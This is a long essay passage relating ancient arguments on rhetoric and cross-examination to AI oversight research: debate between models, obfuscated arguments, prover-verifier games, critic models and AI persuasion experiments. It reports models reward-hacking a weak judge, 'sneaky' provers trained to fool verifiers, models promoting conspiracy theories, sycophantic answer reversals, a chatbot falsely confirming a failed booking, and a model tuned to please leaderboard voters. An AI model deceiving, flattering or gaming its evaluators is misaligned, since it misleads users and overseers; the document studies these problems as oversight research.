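The third line contradicts the defendant, but it doesn't follow from the first two. The first line is that adulterers behave in this way, and the third would follow only if no one else did. Aristotle calls this the fallacy of the consequent, in which people assume that if B follows from A, then A follows from B. For example, the ground is wet after rain, so people who see wet ground conclude that it has rained.

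The flaw in the argument is harder to spot when it is put as an enthymeme. A prosecutor who only asks the jurors to look at the man's clothes, and to wonder where he was going at midnight, never states the first premise. The jurors supply it themselves, and they may supply the false version. But the defendant's reply is also short, since he only has to mention that musicians dress up and walk home late too.

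*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) gives a modern example of a similar fallacy: if milder punishments deter crime, the state should not use capital punishment; milder punishments don't deter crime; so the state should use capital punishment. The conclusion doesn't follow, since there may be other reasons against capital punishment, but people who already favour it tend to find the argument convincing.

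### Arguing both sides before Aristotle

The sophists had used the two-sided exercise for decades. The *Dissoi Logoi* ("Double Arguments"), an anonymous set of notes from about 400 BC, opens by arguing that good and bad are the same, because illness is bad for the patient but good for the doctor, and death is bad for the dying but good for the undertaker. The author then argues that good and bad are different. If they were the same, someone who owed his parents much good would also owe them much harm. He ends the chapter by siding with the second argument, so he did not think opposing arguments were always equally strong.

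Protagoras taught that every matter has two opposed arguments. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (166d–167b), Socrates, speaking for Protagoras, says that a doctor changes a patient's condition with drugs, while a sophist uses words to replace people's beliefs with ones that are better but no truer. On that view, Aristotle's claim that the truth is easier to argue for makes little sense, because neither side of a question is truer than the other.

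Aristotle replies with a stock defence from the handbooks (1402a17–28). A weak man on trial for assault says that he was unlikely to attack anyone. A strong man says that he was also unlikely to do it, because he knew everyone would suspect him. Both appeal to probability, but the strong man's argument holds only under special conditions, and he presents it as if it held generally. Aristotle says that this is what it means to make the weaker argument the stronger, and that people were right to resent Protagoras for promising it.

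If Aristotle was right that the truth is easier to argue for, a student who argued both sides of many questions before a judge would win more often when defending the truth. If truth gave no help, the student would win equally often on either side.

### Two models and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such contests to train AI because some questions are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

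In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but only has to assess the last point raised.

The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is Aristotle's view, with an opponent added to do the refuting. The scheme also offers a way around his worry about long chains of reasoning, because the judge sees only one branch of the argument.

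Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a trillion. To defend her total, she must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way. After about 40 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice therefore cannot defend a false total, even though the judge only does some addition and checks one number.

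### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of the same model, one for each answer, argued for three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, so a program marked any quotation that appeared in it.

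For comparison, the researchers tested an arrangement they call consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single model. The model argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Single advocate | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

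The researchers also ran Aristotle's exercise as a tournament with 20 debaters, which they made by combining four language models with different ways of selecting arguments. They rated each debater separately for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and the gap grew with their general skill, so better debaters made the judge more accurate. But when a single advocate argued alone, selecting for persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

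When people chose wrongly after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen quotations poorly. Aristotle would have blamed the speaker. When people chose wrongly after hearing a single advocate, the most common cause was their own failure to draw out the passages that hurt the advocate's case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same problem in earlier experiments with human judges, who made many errors because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

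The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Aristotle similarly distinguishes arguments, which a speaker has to construct, from contracts or witnesses, which he only has to use (1355b35–39). The tournament supports his claim for cases in which both sides can produce evidence that neither made up.

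In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. All the judges were models. Three tasks again hid a text from the judge. The others, which included mathematics, logic and science, gave debaters and judges the same information, but the debaters were more capable than most of the judges.

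Debate beat the single advocate on every task. Compared with letting judges answer alone, debate helped most judges when a text was hidden from them, but otherwise it gave little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better without it. Much of the gain in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws the same inference from earlier studies in which debate's advantage shrank once judges could see the passage.

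Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judges believed a single advocate about as readily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Training on those verdicts would reinforce the model's own mistakes. When the advocate faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

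### Errors that nobody can find

Bob can defeat a false count of primes only if he knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that this is a serious weakness. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

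Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors except 1 and itself, then splits this into two claims, that it has no other factors below some number X and that it has none from X upwards. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could keep identifying a false one as the ranges shrank would be able to factor the number.

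In ordinary subjects, the dishonest debater can build his case in steps. He picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim is true and implies his answer, then supports it with another claim chosen the same way. When his answer is wrong, he soon has many plausible claims, some of them false, and even he doesn't know which.

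If such an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error, a judge with time to check 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

Aristotle discusses a case like this, Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that the conclusion was false, but Aristotle says that proving it false, even ten thousand times, does not solve the argument, because a solution has to show where the reasoning goes wrong (*Sophistical Refutations* 179b17–24). The adulterer's accuser can be answered in a sentence, whereas philosophers worked on Zeno's paradoxes for centuries. A judge who expects a quick answer to every false argument will therefore sometimes accept a false conclusion.

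Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a new kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim without having to find the false one. The prover must then show that one of the estimates is wrong.

Suppose a prover's argument has 100 steps, and one is false but neither side can identify it. The estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being true. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. The prover can't gain by attacking an estimate, because it can't identify the false step either.

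This reply also works against an honest prover whose argument has 100 correct steps, because small doubts about each step would add up. The guarantee therefore applies only to questions whose answers are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the result. That excludes a long proof that fails if any one step is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would need to show before relying on debate for safety, depends on both this stability assumption and a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

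### People as judges in 2026

Most judges in real life have opinions before they hear the speeches. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people judging claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. The design led about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the single advocate. There was no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

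People chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. But the group that heard a debate started below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so guessing at random afterward would have given them almost 9 of the 16 points they gained. The debates did help, but accuracy remained well below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations.

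Confident answers show a similar difference. In the story debates, answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Comparable answers in the study by Carro and colleagues, which also included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, were right 74% of the time.

Model judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, lone judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance.

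Aristotle's worry about style also has some support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include a fallacy or exploit first impressions. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single technique.

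This is less damaging to debate than it seems, because the researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or complain about the jargon. People who correctly identified the side with the rewritten speeches chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so an opponent who drew attention to the trick might have reduced its effect. But only 30% of people identified that side unaided.

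The truth had little visible advantage in these stories. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages close to chance. Each story always used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap. The researchers had also chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious.

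### What happens when debaters train

All these debaters were models that the researchers had only instructed to argue. The original proposal was to train them, which could let them learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

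When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward increased as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only slightly above the 72.6% peak without the critic, but it stayed near that level instead of falling. A model trained directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

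The critic's objections had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct. It could argue against a correct solution as easily as a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when nobody restricts the players. Athenian courts restricted speakers with a water-clock. A short limit also rules out some sound objections that don't fit into 150 words, a drawback Aristotle would have recognised.

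### Persuasion without an opponent

Most people who talk to a chatbot hear only one side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth has an advantage in that situation. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved.

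| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to make things up, falsehood persuaded people about as well as truth on average. This counts against the natural instinct for truth that Aristotle relied on, at least for listeners who start out undecided and can't check claims as they hear them. There were some signs of the instinct, though. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after hearing it debunked than for one after hearing it promoted.

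Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting the theory by about two thirds and left debunking almost as strong as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was still less persuasive than before. This fits the second ground of Aristotle's claim, that the facts favour one side, because a speaker limited to accurate claims has fewer arguments available for a false conclusion.

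But the instruction did not remove the effect. The model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Models also differ in how they behave without that instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and people assigned to hear it promote a theory ended up believing that theory 14 points less.

After the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the model had misled them and why its claims were false. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is good evidence that a lie can be refuted once someone answers it. However, the correction had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks, because it came last and included a disclosure that the earlier speaker had been deceptive.

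Aristotle's advice to prepare an answer to the unjust speaker has therefore held up better than his trust in the audience. Truth gains most when an equally capable opponent can reply, and when the dispute can be narrowed to a quotation or a single step that the judge can check. Requiring the speaker to be accurate helps when there is no opponent, but the listener then depends on the speaker to comply.

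## Does cross-questioning in short answers protect the listener?

A listener who hears only one speaker can still ask questions. Socrates' main defence against orators was to ask them for short answers instead of speeches, then look for contradictions. Athenian jurors could only shout at a speaker, but chatbot users can question the model at any time. In experiments, though, the chance to reply has not stopped AI models from changing people's minds. Questions protect listeners better when they can check the answers against something the speaker doesn't control.

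### Why Socrates wanted short answers

Early in Plato's *Gorgias*, Chaerephon asks which craft Gorgias practises, and Polus replies that it is the finest of all (448c). Socrates points out that nobody had asked how good it was (448e). He asks Gorgias to continue by question and answer and save his long speeches for another time (449b). Gorgias boasts that nobody can say the same things in fewer words, and for a while he answers with little more than "Yes" and "With speech" (449c–d).

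Protagoras is less willing to give short answers. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he is losing an argument about justice when Socrates asks whether a thing can be good if it has no use at all. Protagoras says no, then explains that manure is good for a plant's roots but ruins its shoots, and that oil harms plants and animals' hair but is good for human hair (334a–c). The audience applauds. Socrates says that he has a poor memory and needs shorter answers (334c–d). Alcibiades doesn't believe that Socrates is forgetful, but agrees that a speaker can go on until most of his listeners have forgotten the question (336c–d).

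Protagoras asks who should decide how long an answer should be. He says he would never have made his name if he had argued on his opponents' terms (335a). Socrates gets up to leave, and their host stops him. Hippias suggests an umpire to keep the speeches to a moderate length, but Socrates objects that they could not find anyone wiser than Protagoras. They finally agree to take turns as questioner, with the whole company supervising (338a–e). Socrates' method therefore depended on the speaker's consent, which he nearly failed to get, whereas a chatbot user can ask for answers of fifty words.

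Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates compares orators to books, which can neither answer a question nor ask one (329a). If someone asks an orator about a small point, he goes on and on, like a bronze bowl that rings until a hand stops it. Pettersson (2017), in *Dangerous Voices*, reads this as a worry that long speeches deceive people as books do, by leaving no room for question and answer. In the *Phaedrus* (275d–e), Socrates says that written words are like painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when anyone questions them. A text repeats the same thing to every reader, whether or not the reader understands it, and needs its author to defend it. Socrates makes a similar complaint about performers who recite to sway people without giving them a chance to ask questions (277e). Chatbots fix the silence, since they answer questions and adapt their answers to the person asking, but silence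 isn't the only problem with writing.

Socrates also wants the agreement of the person he is questioning, not a majority. When he says that a wrongdoer can't be happy, Polus offers the example of Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia. Polus thinks most Athenians would envy Archelaus. Socrates replies that people refute each other this way in the courts, where one side produces many respectable witnesses and false witnesses sometimes defeat an innocent man (471e–472a). He wants only one witness, Polus himself (472b–c). When Polus later says that nobody in the world would accept such views, Socrates answers that he can take the vote of one man and doesn't talk to the many (473e–474a). A reward model is trained on a count of raters' choices, the kind of evidence Socrates rejects.

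### How Socrates refutes Polus

Polus thinks that it is worse to suffer wrong than to do it. Socrates gets him to agree to the opposite (474c–475e):

1. Polus says that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but that doing wrong is more shameful.
2. He agrees that people call things fine, whether bodies, colours or laws, because they are pleasant, beneficial or both.
3. He agrees that shameful things are the reverse. The more shameful of two things must therefore be more painful, or worse, or both.
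4. He agrees that people who do wrong are not in more pain than people who suffer it.
5. So doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, and must be more shameful because it is worse.
6. This contradicts what Polus said at the start.

The argument shows that Polus can't keep all of these answers, but it doesn't show which one is false. He could return to his original view by denying that doing wrong is more shameful, or by rejecting the account of what makes things fine. Socrates goes further, saying that the truth is never refuted (473b) and later asking whether he hasn't proved his own view true (479e). He would have proved it only if everything Polus conceded was true and the steps were valid.

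One step in Socrates' argument is doubtful. When he introduces pleasure, he says that a beautiful body pleases the people who look at it (Plato, *Gorgias* 474d), but when he turns to pain, he considers only the wrongdoer and the victim (475c). If he had kept to the onlookers, Polus could have said that watching a man do wrong is more painful than watching a man suffer it, and the argument would have stopped there. Polus accepts one small step after another and misses the change, just as listeners in the *Phaedrus* are supposed to miss a deceiver's small steps. Short answers can therefore help a questioner mislead someone as well as expose him. Polus seems to suspect something, since he accepts the result only "by this argument at least" (475e).

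A check for consistency can also miss a careful liar. A thief with a well-rehearsed alibi can answer many questions without contradicting himself, while an honest witness who misremembers the time may soon contradict himself.

### Ancient complaints about the method

Callicles calls Socrates a demagogue (Plato, *Gorgias* 482c–e). He says Polus admitted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it only because he was ashamed to say what he really thought. If Callicles is right, popular opinion decided the argument, because Polus was too embarrassed to contradict it in front of an audience. Socrates partly concedes this, saying that Gorgias and Polus were so bashful that they contradicted themselves before a large company (487a–b).

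Cross-questioning works only if the person answering says what he believes, and Socrates does not always insist on this. When Protagoras is ashamed to say that a man can be sensible in acting unjustly, Socrates lets him answer on behalf of the many people who think so (333c). A chatbot's concessions are also unreliable, because sycophantic models give up correct answers when a user objects. A user who gets a chatbot to contradict itself may have exposed an error, or only its tendency to give way under pressure.

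Isocrates, in *Against the Sophists* (7–8), complains that professional disputers watch for contradictions in what people say but miss inconsistencies in what they do. They offer to teach wisdom and happiness for a small fee while being in great need themselves. He adds that people who follow their opinions are more consistent and more successful than those who claim exact knowledge. Socrates took no fees, so the complaint about fees doesn't apply to him, but the complaint about words and deeds does apply to his method. The chatbot that told a couple their anniversary table was waiting, when the booking had failed, could have answered further questions with consistent assurances, whereas a phone call to the restaurant would have revealed the failure.

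### Champions of debate against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

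| Human persuaders | Movement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers gave the human experts good conditions. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, each had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

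These were already conversations, and in the policy experiments a typical one had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Participants could object or ask whatever they liked, and they could leave after the second exchange. Even so, among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human. The experiments had no group that only read a speech, so they can't show whether the chance to reply helped people resist persuasion, only that it wasn't enough to stop many of them from changing their minds. They also didn't test Socrates' method, because the participants had come to discuss a policy, not to look for contradictions.

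The second experiment came closer to testing his demand for short answers. The researchers first coached 43 of the human debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, these debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

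The researchers then restricted the AI's replies, which normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. They cut the average to 55 words and made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply, close to the debaters' own length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0. The conversations had as many exchanges as before, so less contact did not cause the drop.

Socrates was therefore right that limiting a speaker's answers makes him less persuasive. But the effect was small. Without the limits, the AI moved people by roughly 14 points, and with them it still moved people by about 10, as much as the best human group in the study. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

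The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. They also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. This correlation is weaker evidence than the test of shorter replies, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, but it agrees with the earlier study of British political opinion. Protagoras's audience seems to have responded in much the same way when it applauded his facts about manure and oil.

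Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue against them, which was also Alcibiades' complaint.

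Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The lasting effect of a single conversation is therefore small, but many people talk with chatbots every day, and nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

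### Questions that count as checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes when questioning a model gives someone good grounds for accepting a claim. A question counts as a check only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, no matter how the model answers. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence, though they can help a person decide what to check next.

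The paper's example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser notices that a speaker, Lee, appears twice and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model must point to the two entries, which run from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 10:15 to 10:45. They overlap, so the claim is false. Accepting the schedule takes more work than rejecting it, because a few good answers don't show that everything else fits. The organiser can list every requirement in advance and check some at random, so that the model can't steer the questions away from a conflict.

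Socrates compared Polus's answers only with each other, whereas the organiser compares the model's answers with records the model cannot change, and so can test whether they are true as well as consistent.

People make mistakes when they check things. Suppose a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability *q*, and the person carries out the check properly with probability *c*. The chance that the false claim passes is then at most

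$$1 - c(1-q)$$

The table uses invented values, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.95. It also assumes that the model always answers adequately when its claim is true, and that the person rejects the claim after a single failure.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

More questions protect better against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Tired people also check less carefully, which lowers *c*. Breaking an argument into small pieces can also introduce errors. The paper describes earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

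These guarantees are mathematical, and the paper did not test them on people. In its simulations, one model questioned another about its answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. Answers that were not revised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Most questions about politics or personal life also lack anything like the conference records, so a user would not know how likely a false answer was to fail.

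### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to write answers whose errors are easy to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, and they were less accurate and slower after the model's training than before it.

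The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong but convince the verifier.
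3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier learns to recognize errors from the prover's solutions in the sneaky role, and in the helpful role the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can follow. Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training and were correct much more often.

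The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role. This setup resembles preference training. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly.

The game had several drawbacks. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, which the researchers call a "legibility tax". They also needed a known answer to every problem. Training became unstable with a very small verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The game also trains a skilled deceiver. In later rounds, a sneaky solution might be sound except that it turned one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of these errors as the rounds went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may be flawed.

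They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader, to avoid losing accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, did this with small models. Their translator must keep the solver's answer while making the reasoning easier for a verifier to check. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in a way similar to the original game. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since Kim and Lee say the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translated proof can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it, which is enough for a sum but not for someone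 who wants to know why a model recommended something.

In both studies, the verifier reads a finished solution without asking questions. The training makes a written text easier to check, but a reader still can't question it and get an answer.

### Critic models

A listener who doesn't know what to ask can use another model to look for faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critic models to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

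But the critics also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but invented fewer. Invented bugs are a familiar risk of training critics with human feedback, as McAleese and colleagues did, because a reviewer can prefer a criticism that sounds sharp even if it is wrong.

Researchers have since tried rewards that depend less on how a criticism sounds. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic comments on a program, another model rewrites it, and a computer tests the new version. No person has to write example critiques. A critic trained only to produce good rewrites may be poor at judging whether the original was wrong. *RefCritic* (2025) therefore rewards correct judgments as well as comments that lead to better answers, and *Critique-RL* (2025)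 trains the two abilities in two stages.

Critic models can make the same mistake as Polus. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that many first-draft critiques followed the original reasoning and repeated its calculations, so they often missed the errors. The paper added a second round in which the critic re-examines the same reasoning step and criticises its own first critique.

Training a model to criticize can improve its own work, but only alongside ordinary training. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model trained on both programming problems and critiques scored 59.0 on a set of programming problems, 2.4 points more than one trained only on problems. A model trained only on critiques did worse than one with ordinary training. Most of this research deals with code and mathematics, where tests or known answers can show whether a criticism was right, but no such test could have shown Polus which of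 his answers to give up.

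## Whose approval should count?

Debates, cross-questioning and critic models all still need a person, or a program standing in for one, to decide which answer wins. A developer can give that decision to the public, experts, a model that applies written criteria, or a program that checks the answer. Greek writers faced similar choices when they asked who should award festival prizes, who should advise the Assembly, and how much a court should leave to its jurors.

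### Prizes by show of hands

In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian discusses with two other men how to judge performances. He reports a common view that the prize should go to whoever gives the most pleasure to the most people (657e), then imagines a contest, open to any kind of act, to please the whole city (658a–d). The rule can't pick a winner until someone decides who votes, because different groups prefer different acts. Small children would give the prize to a puppet show and older boys to a comedy. Educated women, young men and most of the public would choose a tragedy, and old men a recital of Homer.

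The Athenian accepts pleasure as the standard, but only the pleasure of the best and best-educated people (658e–659a). A judge also needs courage, because he may know which performance is best and still give in to a noisy crowd. His job is to teach the audience rather than learn from it (659b). The Athenian complains that spectators in Sicily and Italy award the prize by a show of hands. Poets then write to suit the spectators' poor taste, so the spectators teach the poets. The spectators' taste suffers too, because they no longer see characters better than themselves (659b–c).

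The argument is circular. Three old men agree that the old men's favourite should win because, in their opinion, epic is the best poetry. A child who loves puppets could argue the same way for puppets. Plato also admires Egypt, where he believes art had stayed the same for ten thousand years (656e–657b), but a judge who never learns from an audience may never find out that he is wrong.

Later in the dialogue, Plato describes how Athens came to this state (700a–701b). Educated officials once listened to music in silence while attendants kept the crowd quiet with a rod. Then poets mixed the traditional kinds of song and behaved as if the listener's pleasure were the only standard. Audiences grew noisy, and a "theatrocracy", or rule by the audience, replaced the rule of the best. Plato blames this for disobedience to parents, laws and gods, without offering evidence. He concedes that a democracy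 of free men in music alone would not have been very alarming (701a), but says the harm came when people who had judged songs concluded that they could judge everything.

### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena works much like the Sicilian theatres. Anyone can submit a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The operators then use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and soon became the industry's best-known leaderboard, which gave developers a strong reason to please its voters.

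The operators have tried to separate what voters like about an answer's content from what they like about its presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported a first attempt, which amounts to adding a term for style to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + s)}}$$

Here *r* is the score of the model that wrote each answer, and *s* is the advantage answer A gets from being longer or more heavily formatted than B. The operators estimate the effect of style from all the votes, so each model's score reflects only the part of its success that style doesn't explain. This changed the ranking.

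*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by LMArena (now Arena), added emoji and tone. Length had more than five times the effect of any other feature. Arena also reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost even to very negative ones, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These findings are all correlations. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, in which case correcting for length would take away credit the model had earned.

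In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the leaderboard, where it reached second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth after the correction for style, and the standard version came 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

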